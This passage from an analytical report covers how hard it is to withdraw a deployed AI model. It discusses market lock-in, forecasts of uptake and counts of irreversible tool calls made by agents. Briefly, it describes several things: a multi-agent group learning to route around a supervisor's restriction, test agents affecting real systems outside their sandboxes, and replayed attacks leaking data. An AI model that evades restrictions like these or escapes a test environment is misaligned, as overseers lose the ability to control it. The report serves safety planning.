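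Correcting the outcome gets expensive quickly. When B leads by eight organisations, a law firm loses only 0.2 by choosing A, so a subsidy of 0.3 would make A the better choice. After 50 more organisations have chosen B, the lead is 58 and the subsidy would have to exceed 20.2, twice what A was worth to a law firm at the start. This is why Arthur argues that ordinary taxes and subsidies don't easily move a locked-in market.

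Arthur's model does not fit AI exactly. Its adopters choose one technology for good, whereas many firms use several AI models and upgrade often. Nobody owns the technologies in it, so no owner can cut the price of A to win back law firms. Lock-in also depends on the benefits continuing to grow, and Arthur notes that if they level off, the two technologies can share the market. A tool that works with A's interface might work with B's after a small change, and then each extra user of B would add little to its lead.

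The formula is therefore unlikely to predict the exact number of users at which a real market locks in, but it does show which two things to measure: how strongly customers prefer the alternative and how much they gain from other people's use. It also shows that market share alone is a poor guide. If each extra user added only 0.01, B would need a lead of more than 300 users before law firms chose it over A.

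### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes chose its layout in 1873 because the type bars of his machine jammed when the letters were in alphabetical order. Arthur describes how employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. August Dvorak's rival layout appeared in 1932, and its supporters claimed it was much faster.

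The economic historian Paul David made the case of the QWERTY keyboard famous in 1985. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, he identified three conditions behind it: the parts of the system, such as typists and machines, depended on one another; costs per user fell as more people adopted the layout; and the investment was hard to reverse, because training in one layout is little use on another.

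In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that markets get stuck with inferior products in this way. They had already challenged the facts of the keyboard case in 1990. Here they argue more generally that if everyone would gain by switching, someone has a reason to organise the switch, and that if organising it would cost more than it is worth, staying is the better choice.

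David repeated a claim that a typist recovered the cost of learning Dvorak's layout within ten days of starting to retrain. If that was true, an employer with 500 typists could have bought Dvorak typewriters, retrained everyone and come out ahead within weeks, without waiting for any other company. If few employers did that, either they didn't believe the claim or it was wrong.

Path dependence means that past choices limit present ones. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of it.

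| Degree | What happened | An AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | People are committed to an early choice, but it was as good as any other | A firm picks one of two equally good models and builds on it |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | A model has a fault that no test could have found before release |
| Third | People knew of a better option and could have taken it, but did not | Customers know that a safer model is worth the cost of moving, but each waits for the others |

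"Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History" treats first- and second-degree path dependence as common and compatible with the standard view of markets, and third-degree path dependence as hard to prove. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a market has failed, but it doesn't settle whether a deployment is hard to undo. Developers should worry about second-degree cases before release, because the fault appears only after customers have built on the model, when leaving is expensive even though nobody made an avoidable error.

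No company could move every typist from QWERTY to a new keyboard, but the developer of a hosted model can give notice, offer a replacement and move everyone on the same day. Lock-in to one hosted model should therefore be easier to escape than lock-in to QWERTY, as long as the developer wants to end it. A regulator that wants customers to leave a developer altogether would have to find someone else to organise the move.

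### Decisions that stay correctable

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related problem. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He argued that better forecasting would not solve this, and that people should instead choose options they can correct later. Such a decision has four features:

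- **It is easy to correct.** People find mistakes quickly and can fix them cheaply. For the retailer, this means checking a sample of the agent's emails every day and having a second model ready.
- **The system is easy to control.** The retailer can stop the agent from changing account records while still letting it answer questions.
- **It is flexible.** The retailer keeps options open, for instance by signing a one-year contract when a five-year one would be cheaper.
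- **It is insensitive to error.** The result is tolerable even if the original assumptions were wrong. If the agent misreads 10% of complaints, customers wait longer, but nobody loses a warranty.

All four precautions have drawbacks. The second model needs testing, the short contract may cost more, and an agent with fewer powers does less work. A firm that expects nothing to go wrong will see these precautions as waste, so a developer shouldn't assume its customers have taken them.

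### Which signs come early enough

Entrenchment is the process by which a model becomes harder to switch away from as its use grows. An indicator of entrenchment can affect a release decision only if it is available before release or while the model still has few customers.

| Indicator | When it is available | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching drill with trial customers | Before release | Hours, money and quality lost in moving to a named fallback |
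| Share of trial customers using agents or fine-tuning | Before release | How many would face the most expensive kinds of move |
| Share of customers whose fallback has passed their own tests | Before release, then monthly | How many could keep working after a sudden withdrawal |
| Share of new customers who would prefer another model on its merits | First months after release | How far other people's choices are driving new ones |
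| Shy's estimate | Once prices and market shares exist | A rough average cost of leaving |
| Timing and size of moves after a retirement | After withdrawal | What customers actually had to do |
| Protests from users | After withdrawal | Costs that users bear themselves, including attachment |

The fourth indicator, which comes from Arthur's model, is the share of new customers who choose a model against their own preference. In the simple version above, no law firm chooses B against its own preference until the lead reaches eight, and then they all do, so the indicator would change too late. Real customers' preferences vary in strength, and Arthur expects that in such a market the share would rise gradually as the lead grows. A developer or regulator could therefore ask new customers each month which model they would choose if nobody else used either. If the share choosing against their preference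 rises from 5% to 20%, the market is probably becoming harder to reverse, even if the leading model's market share has hardly changed.

The switching drill is the most direct way to measure switching costs, and a developer can run it during a trial. The developer asks perhaps ten customers with different kinds of products to move one real task to the fallback, then records the hours spent and the drop in quality. A firm that has used the model for only a month will have few habits to change, so the results are probably a lower bound on how hard switching will be. Repeating the drill with the same customers after six months would show how quickly switching gets harder.

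## Forecasting how fast a new model will be taken up

The number of copies, the number of dependent products and the difficulty of switching to another model all grow with use. A withdrawal that would have been easy in the first week can be hard by the sixth month, so a developer needs to forecast how fast use will grow.

A developer might decide that it can easily withdraw a hosted model while fewer than 10,000 firms use it. (The lock-in threshold in the previous section is another possible limit.) If the model launches with 500 firms and the number doubles every two weeks, reaching 10,000 takes a 20-fold increase, or about 4.3 doublings. The developer then has between eight and nine weeks to find any serious fault. If the number doubles every week, it has half as long.

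### The Bass model

The standard formula for the spread of a new product comes from the marketing researcher Frank Bass, who published it in 1969. He divided buyers into innovators, who buy on their own initiative, and imitators, who buy because others have:

*dF/dt = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)*

*F* is the share of eventual users who already have the product, and *dF/dt* is how much that share grows per year. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the rate at which people adopt without influence from earlier users. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, is how strongly earlier users draw in new ones. At launch, *q* has little effect because *F* is close to zero.

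Across many past products, *p* has averaged about 0.03 and *q* about 0.38. With those values, people who don't yet have the product adopt it at a rate of 3% a year at launch. Once half of the eventual users have it, the rate for the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. The number of new users peaks at:

*ln(q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q) = ln(12.67) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years*

In the Bass diffusion model, a product with average parameters (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) reaches only about 4% of its eventual users in the first year. New adoptions peak after about six years, when 46% of eventual users have the product. The maker of an average product therefore has a long time to find faults before most users have it.

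Use of language models seems to peak much sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, estimated how many scientific papers used each of 62 models each year after release. Use peaked after about 4.0 years for models released in 2019, but after 1.5 years for those released in 2023. The comparison with Bass is loose because she counts all use in a year and he counts only new users. Her data also stop at the end of 2025, so they can't show a 2023 model peaking in its fourth year. Still, release year predicted the time to peak better than a model's size, design or openness did.

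### ChatGPT and the average curve

To use the Bass formula before a release, a forecaster has to supply *p*, *q* and the number of eventual users. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) sets all three from outside the model. The number of eventual users is the hardest to guess. The table compares ChatGPT's growth with the average curve, assuming six billion eventual users, roughly every adult in the world.

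| Time since launch | Average Bass curve | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | 2.5 million | 1 million |
| 2 months | 31 million | More than 30 million |
| 2 years 8 months | 760 million | 700 million a week |
| 3 years 8 months | 1.2 billion | More than 1 billion |

The early figures for ChatGPT are uncertain. Korzekwa (2023) traced the figure of one million users to a single tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The widely reported figure of 100 million users after two months was a web-traffic company's estimate. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers 30 million more reliable because it came from two people who knew the real numbers. The later figures come from OpenAI, as reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

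The average curve comes surprisingly close to the real numbers, but only because it assumes six billion eventual users, and nobody could have known in 2022 whether six billion or two billion was right. With two billion, the curve gives 10 million users after two months and about 250 million after two years and eight months, roughly a third of the real numbers.

ChatGPT has since stopped following the average curve, on which the number of new users keeps rising until early 2029. It gained about 29 million weekly users a month between July 2025 and late February 2026, when it had 900 million, but at most about 20 million a month over the next five months. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a report that growth slowed after the backlash to GPT-5 and because of competition. OpenAI may therefore have lost users in the dispute over replacing GPT-4o,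 as well as having to bring the old model back.

Growth also varies between groups. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at one elite college, found that 80% of students had adopted generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. By February 2024, 15 months after the launch, only 23% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. The developer of a study tool would badly underestimate its uptake by using the national figure.

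### Forecasting fine-tunes and downloads

For open-weight models, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, adapted a formula that predicts how often scientists will cite a paper. They used it mainly to predict how many fine-tunes a model will have *t* months after release:

*c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1)*

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *m* is a scaling constant that they set to 1. The other three values differ for each model:

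- **Relative fitness (λ)** sets the eventual total, which is *e^λ* − 1.
- **Immediacy (μ)** sets how soon the growth comes.
- **Longevity (σ)** sets how long it lasts.

With λ = 5, μ = 1.79 and σ = 1, a model would have 11 fine-tunes after six months, 43 after a year and 97 after two years, and would level off at 147.

Bhandari and colleagues report that the formula fits most models well, but it failed for ten of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All ten came out in the second half of 2024, only months before the study, so they had the shortest records. Some of the successful fits are also implausible. The fitted values for Qwen1.5-0.5B imply an eventual 1.7 billion fine-tunes, more than 600 times the number of models of every kind on Hugging Face in February 2026.

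They also used the formula to forecast downloads of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Based on the first 20 days of data, they predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. According to Lambert and Brand, the model had 24.8 million by May 2026, so the forecast was more than 50 times too high. Comparing the forecast with the rest of the market would have caught the error, since all the language models that Lambert and Brand track had only 339 million downloads combined by March 2025.

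Part of the problem was a lack of historical data. Hugging Face shows the public only a running total of downloads for each model, so Bhandari and colleagues had to start recording daily totals themselves in September 2024. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used the site's internal weekly records back to June 2020, with repeat downloads removed. A forecaster with those records could test a formula on many complete launches.

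Lambert and Brand's own method, from 2026, is simpler. Their relative adoption metric divides a model's downloads at a given age by the downloads that the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age. They publish scores at 7 and 90 days for ten recent models. A forecast that assumed each model would keep its 7-day score would have been within a factor of two at day 90 for seven of the ten.

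The other three forecasts would have been much worse. MiniMax M2.1's score fell from 4.16 to 0.78, and DeepSeek OCR's fell from 12.68 to 3.78. Kimi K2.5's rose from 1.64 to 9.55, so the forecast would have been 1.8 million downloads when the actual number was 10.4 million.

A first-week score also comes too late for an open-weight release, because thousands of people already have copies by then. Before release, the developer can only look at how widely its earlier models were taken up, and that can mislead. GLM 4.7 had 685,000 downloads after 90 days, while its successor GLM-5 had 8.1 million, almost 12 times as many. Kimi K2.5 had more than nine times as many as its predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking.

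Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, tried to predict a model's popularity from its page and files, most of which a developer could prepare before release. They compared the most downloaded 10% of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80%. Given one model from each group, their best classifier would pick the popular one about 86% of the time. Accuracy fell when they trained the classifier on one kind of model or publisher and tested it on another. They collected the pages at least six months after each model's release, so some of the long documentation they associate with popularity may have been written because the model was popular. The method could help a developer judge whether a model will be popular, but it can't predict how many downloads the model will get.

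### Default models

A hosted model that becomes the default in an existing product doesn't spread from person to person at all. ChatGPT has run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and several other models since its launch, and most users didn't have to do anything to move from one to the next. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, the product already had about 700 million weekly users. The developer can calculate uptake directly:

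*Users on the first day = users of the product × share of them whom the developer switches*

Switching 1% of 700 million people to a new model in a day gives it 7 million users, seven times as many as ChatGPT gained in its first five days. The faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached everyone in about a day, before OpenAI had recognised the fault. A model released as the default can therefore become hard to withdraw before its developer detects a problem.

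New features spread differently, because people choose whether to use them. When OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, a million people signed up in one hour, according to Altman (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He called the demand "biblical", so OpenAI apparently had not forecast it well.

Making a model the default also doesn't determine how deeply people come to depend on it. Firms that name a model in their own software still decide when to move to a new one, and most of the projects in Kim's study of retired models moved late. A developer therefore needs one figure for the people it will switch to the new model and a separate forecast for the firms that will build on it.

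### Forecasting before release, or capping users instead

Before ChatGPT launched, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an article that Willison (2023) quotes, and ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. The bets were casual rather than careful forecasts, but the employees had inside knowledge of the company, and even the highest guess was at least ten times too low.

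Forecasts for an established product can be much more accurate. OpenAI aimed for a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026). It had between 700 and 900 million, so the target was about 10% to 40% too high, and ChatGPT was still approaching a billion seven months later. Companies may set targets high to motivate staff, so a neutral forecast might have been more accurate.

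These cases suggest rough errors to plan for, although each range rests on only a few examples.

| Kind of release | What the developer can use before release | Error to plan for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default in an existing product | Its own user count and rollout plan | Small, for the number of people who have the model |
| Growth of an established product | Several years of user numbers | 10% to 40% over several months |
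| Open-weight model | Downloads of its previous model | Tenfold or more |
| New kind of product | Guesses about the size of the market | Tenfold or more |

Underestimating initial uptake tenfold leaves a developer with much less time to withdraw a model easily. If the developer in the earlier example starts with 5,000 firms instead of the 500 it forecast, it reaches 10,000 in two weeks instead of more than eight.

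The developer can avoid depending on the forecast by capping the number of users, for example at 10,000 firms. Counting users is useful in any case, because EU regulators also look at user numbers (see the section on law).

The cap has to be large enough for faults to appear. If a fault affects one firm in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 firms for a 95% chance that at least one will encounter it. If the fault affects one firm in 100,000, a cap of 10,000 gives only about a 10% chance. The developer should raise the cap in steps and repeat the switching drill before each increase, since rarer faults will appear only with more firms.

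A cap on accounts may not cover most of the people a model reaches, because business customers such as Notion offer it to their own users. The developer should therefore also limit how far each business customer can expand its use of the model until the next step.

A cap can't work once the weights are public, so the developer can first offer the model on its own servers under a cap and publish the weights only after it has observed enough use.

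## Irreversible actions by AI agents

A cap on users limits how many people a faulty model reaches, but not how much the model does for each of them. This matters most for agents, because an agent can act many times before anyone checks its work.

An agent acts through tool calls. A tool is a function connected to the model, such as one that looks up an order or sends an email. In a tool call, the model writes the tool's name and the details to use. Software outside the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. When a customer complains about a late parcel, a retailer's agent might look up the order, read the courier's tracking page, add a refund to the account and email the customer. The last two calls change something outside the model.

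Switching off the model prevents a fifth call but leaves the refund and the email in place. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, explains that such effects often have no literal undo because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back. The survey also warns that an agent may repeat an action after a restart. If the developer cuts off the retailer's agent just after it issues a refund, and the software later restarts the task from an earlier point, the customer may get a second refund.

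### How much agents do without approval

Integration depth is how far firms have built a model into other systems and how much it may do there without a person's approval. Measuring it therefore requires examining both the agent's tools and its permissions.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. It sorts them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something. Action tools grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though downloads don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser. These are hard to assess in advance because the same mouse click could open a page or submit a payment.

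*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who only watches. The paper treats the level as a design decision separate from the model's capability, so one firm could require approval for every email and another could use the same model with no approvals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of 30 agents, found that two, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started.

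A developer can estimate an agent's level of autonomy before release. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes scoring the code that runs the agent on factors that include which actions it allows and whether a person takes part. This doesn't require running the agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports usage data collected after the release of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

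Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Working time is a rough measure of integration depth, since a faster model can do more in the same time.

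Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were monitoring the agent instead of approving each step. Monitoring works well for code, which a programmer can inspect and revert, but less well for email, which the agent may send before the user interrupts.

Asking users for approval may not provide much protection either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, and the high approval rate could simply mean that most requests are harmless. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that an approval step will catch most mistakes. Anthropic began switching to automated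 checks on 14 August, so later approval figures won't be comparable with those from February.

### Anthropic's count of irreversible actions

The February study also covered agents that other firms had built on Anthropic's models. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified a random sample of 998,481 of these agents' tool calls. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

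These shares come from Claude's classifications. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the calls to check its judgments, although Anthropic compared some of them with internal data. If Claude had wrongly marked even one in 200 ordinary calls as irreversible, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.8%. Claude could also have missed irreversible calls, so the true share could be higher.

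Anthropic's 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound on the involvement visible in the calls. Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, for example because the agent was processing a message that a human had written. Some customers may have staff who check the work afterwards, which the calls would not show. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

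Anthropic also could see only single calls, because it has no reliable way to link calls from the same task. Deleting a file may look irreversible even if an earlier call made a copy. A web request may look harmless, but if the agent has just read a private file, the request could send its contents to an outsider.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code. If only 0.1% of calls in that half were irreversible, the other half would need a rate of 1.5% to bring the average to 0.8%. Anthropic doesn't give the rate for each field, so a company planning a customer-service agent can't tell how far above the average its own rate is likely to be. Sampling by call also gives more weight to tasks that take many steps, as coding tasks often do.

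Some of the calls may not have affected anything real. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its sample went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

The 0.8% also includes irreversible actions that weren't mistakes, since firms presumably wanted to send most of their emails to customers. A developer needs to know how many irreversible actions were wrong and went ahead without anyone checking them. Anthropic's three percentages don't show this, because they don't show how far the categories overlap.

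### From one call to a long task

A small share per call can still mean that irreversible actions are common in long tasks. If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a task of 100 calls contains at least one is:

*1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.55*

That is 55%. For a task of 10 calls the chance is about 8%, and for 300 calls it is about 91%.

Real calls aren't independent, because irreversible actions are concentrated in certain kinds of work. Suppose that 5% of tasks belong to agents that contact customers in 16% of their calls, and that the other 95% never involve an irreversible action. The average is still 0.8% of calls, or 0.8 irreversible actions per 100-call task, but only about 5% of these tasks contain any, and those contain 16 on average. The 55% figure, which assumes independent calls, mainly shows how quickly a small share adds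 up. It doesn't predict what will happen to a particular customer.

Calls within one task also affect each other. An agent that has misread the retailer's refund policy will probably make the same mistake in every email until someone corrects it. Errors can be linked across customers too. As Stein points out, many agents run on the same models, so one bad update could cause failures in all of them at once. A developer that assumed errors were independent would expect them at a low, steady rate and be unprepared for thousands in one afternoon.

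### Five classes of reversibility

Counting irreversible actions requires a rule for deciding which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five Reversibility Classes by what it would take to recover if the call did what the agent asked.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changed nothing outside | Showing which edits a programmer has selected for the next save | Act freely |
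| R1, restorable | Putting back the earlier state exactly | Saving edits to a project's history in Git, a program that tracks versions of code | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that gives an acceptable result | Creating a database table, which someone can delete but which may leave a small empty table behind | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
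| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing a programmer's selection of edits, which the programmer may have to make again by hand | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Sending a message to someone outside the organisation | Never act without authorisation |

A call with several effects gets the class of its worst one, and a call that the system doesn't recognise goes into R4.

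R1 requires exact restoration, so all three conditions from the start of this report must hold: there is a full record, the operator has the authority to undo the change alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of the retailer's account changes could meet the first condition. The second fails if the retailer needs its payment company to reverse a refund, and the third fails if the customer has already spent the money.

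An action's reversibility class can depend on preparation as well as on the tool. Waghmare and Sufi put a database-writing tool in R4 because it makes its changes permanent before reporting back, so they can't be rolled back. When they saved the old values first, they could restore the changed record, as long as nobody had edited it since. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software. When they closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

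Researchers disagree about whether a sent email is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes and counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, as do Waghmare and Sufi. If the retailer's agent makes nine reversible calls and sends one email per complaint, 10% of its calls are irreversible under the stricter rule and none are under the other. The stricter rule seems better to me for deciding whether to release a model, since a correction doesn't help a customer who has already acted on the first email.

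Zhai and colleagues also propose a measure that a developer can calculate before an agent runs:

*Reversibility ratio = tools that change nothing or whose effects someone can undo exactly ÷ all the agent's tools*

If the retailer's agent has four tools (order lookup, tracking, account edits and email) and account edits can be undone exactly, its ratio is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool, so an agent that emails every customer scores the same as one that sends a single email a year. Zhai and colleagues argue that in a task of *n* steps, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* steps will have costs that nobody can avoid if plans change. That holds only if irreversible tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's steps as they do of its tool list.

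They recommend changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an action or by leaving irreversible steps until last. The retailer could hold each outgoing email for an hour, so that sending it would be fully reversible during that time.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It puts 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. These are shares of the tools on offer, not of calls, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's figure of 0.8% of calls.

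It takes less work to get labels from the people who make the tools. MCP, for instance, lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison. The makers' labels differed from the registry for 118 tools (about 25%), and were more cautious for 85 of those and less cautious for 33. Some differences were unavoidable because MCP has no mark for "compensable". But for 20 tools, an agent following the makers' labels could have acted without the approval that the registry required.

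The registry's own labels are also uncertain. A reviewer rated 148 of its tools and agreed with the registry on 75, or 51%. Most of the disagreement was about the middle classes:

| Registry class | Tools rated | Reviewer agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The sample deliberately included many tools from the middle classes, which make up only 16% of the registry, so agreement across the whole registry would probably be higher than 51%. Still, the reviewer put 30 of the 31 R1 tools in the sample in a more serious class, which is worrying because R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking first.

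The reviewer also moved 35 tools from lower classes into R4. If that pattern held across the whole registry, about 31% of the tools would be irreversible, compared with the registry's 21%. A count of irreversible actions could therefore change by about half depending on who labels the tools.

This review wasn't independent. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools, and AI tools had also helped draft the registry. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that at least one of the AI's proposals was wrong, because it overlooked an option that lets a browser search write to a file. Their other checks are mostly narrow. The classifier passed all 738 tests, but Waghmare and Sufi had derived the expected answers from the classifier's own rules, so the tests show only that the software applies those rules correctly.

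One experiment supports looking at whole tasks instead of single calls. Researchers replayed recorded attacks on agents and found 29 successful ones in which they could identify the action responsible. Requiring approval whenever an agent tried to change something would have triggered a request before 18 of those actions. Adding a rule that treats web requests as possible leaks after an agent has read data covered all 29, with only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 additional cases depended on treating web requests this way, and every recording came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

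### Reversibility of groups of agents

Several agents working together can get around a restriction that would stop any one of them. In *From Emergence to Reversibility* (November 2026), Han and Boyle use the example of a delivery company. Planning agents issue routes, checking agents verify them, dispatching agents send out vehicles and repair agents fix broken communication links. At first, a supervisor can close a region to deliveries by withholding its routes. Then the checking agents learn to keep old routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore failed links. The next time the supervisor withholds a region's routes, a checking agent passes an old one to a dispatching agent through a repaired link, and the vehicles still go there.

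No agent has broken a rule, and deliveries had looked normal until then. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but that no longer closes the region.

Han and Boyle call a group of agents reversible if someone with authority can remove one of its abilities, keep it removed while the agents adapt, and safely restore useful work later. Put formally, at every stage of the group's development there must be at least one authorised intervention that meets two conditions:

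- **Risk ceiling.** The worst-case chance of the forbidden outcome, allowing for the agents' attempts to adapt, stays at or below a set limit.
- **Service floor.** The group keeps doing at least a set amount of useful work.

Suppose the ceiling is a 1% chance that a vehicle enters the closed region, and the floor is 90% of normal deliveries elsewhere. The figures below are invented.

| Intervention | Risk | Service | Meets both conditions? |
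| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding routes, at launch | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withholding routes, after the agents have learned | 30% | 95% | No |
| Requiring a current permit for every dispatch | 0.8% | 92% | Yes |
| Shutting everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

If the company adds the permit check before the agents learn to reuse routes, the group stays reversible throughout. Otherwise, only a shutdown will reliably close the region, and a shutdown fails the service condition.

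This definition covers gradual withdrawal, not the reversal of effects. Han and Boyle say that physical consequences may persist, so a group of agents could count as reversible even though nobody can undo the deliveries it has already made. Unlike a one-off shut-off drill, the definition accounts for restrictions that work at launch but may fail months later as the agents learn.

Han and Boyle propose testing this by copying a group and its history several times, letting each copy develop differently, and then giving all of them the same restriction. The tester would record each copy's forbidden outcomes and useful work. Han and Boyle also suggest that an update should state which restrictions it might weaken. Their paper is a research agenda with no experiments, so nobody yet knows how to find the true worst case or how often ordinary updates break a restriction.

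### Counting irreversible actions before release

A developer can count an agent's irreversible actions before release by running it on realistic tasks in a copy of the systems it will use. For the retailer, that means a copy of the account database, a fake payment service and an email server that records messages without delivering them. The test environment has to be isolated from real systems, since some agents under test in 2026 affected real systems outside their test environments.

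At least two people should label the tools independently before the test, following written rules on questions such as whether a sent email counts as irreversible. If they disagree about a tool, the developer can report the count under both labels.

Software can help with the counting. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to undo each proposed call. It scores each undo step from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the lowest of these scores, so one irreversible step brings it to zero. For example, if Kang, Cho and colleagues are 95% confident that a cancellation works, but it loses 10% of the booking's value, the step scores 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The program normally blocks calls that score below 0.80, but for a count, a developer would want the mode that only records its verdicts.

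Kang and colleagues tested the blocking mode with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service. It raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain, which suggests that a strict rule can also block useful work. A high score doesn't prove that the undo step would succeed, because the program never runs it. During the test, the developer should therefore run the undo steps for a sample of the supposedly reversible calls, including some where someone has changed the same record since the call.

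Suppose the retailer's agent handles 500 test complaints and makes 20,000 tool calls. Of these calls, 600 (3%) are in R4, and 450 of the complaints involve at least one. Staff check all 600 and find 12 mistakes, each in a different complaint, such as a refund promised to the wrong person. The most useful result is the rate of irreversible errors per complaint, which is 12 in 500, or 2.4%. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%. If staff had found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or six errors a day for a retailer with 1,000 complaints a day.

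The developer should run the test once with the approval steps it plans to use and once with automatic approval. The second result is safer to plan with, because Claude Code users approve nearly every request and tend to turn on automatic approval as they gain experience. Interrupting and restarting the agent partway through some tasks would also let the developer count how often it repeats a payment or an email.

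A test like this covers only the tools and tasks that the developer thought to include. A customer might connect the model to a bank account or a factory's control system. The developer can therefore ask trial customers which action tools they plan to connect, and repeat the count with copies of the ones that could do the most damage.

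## Combining the measures for one release decision

Testing an agent gives the developer a rate of irreversible actions. To estimate how much lasting damage a faulty release could do, the developer multiplies that rate by how much people use the model and how long the fault runs. It then adds what continues on copies it can't switch off:

*Harm before shut-off = r × u × T*

*Harm after shut-off = r × u × s × t*

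| Symbol | Meaning | Where the developer gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r | Share of calls with an irreversible effect | Tests of the agent in a copy of its customers' systems |
| u | Calls per day | Uptake forecast, or the cap on use |
| T | Reversal time in days | Drills for the shut-off, past incidents for detection |
| s | Share of use on copies out of reach | The residual share, weighted by use |
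| t | Days for which that use continues | A guess |

In this example, the share of calls that are irreversible (0.8%) comes from Anthropic's sample of tool calls, and the other figures are hypothetical. Suppose agents using a model make 10 million calls a day, of which 80,000 are irreversible. The developer takes five days to detect a fault and one hour to shut the model off. By then, the agents have taken about 403,000 irreversible actions (80,000 a day × 5.04 days).

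Faster detection matters far more than a faster shut-off here. Cutting the shut-off time from an hour to a minute would prevent about 3,300 irreversible actions, while detecting the fault one day sooner would prevent 80,000. Shut-off time matters more for faults that someone notices immediately, such as an attack that sets off an alarm.

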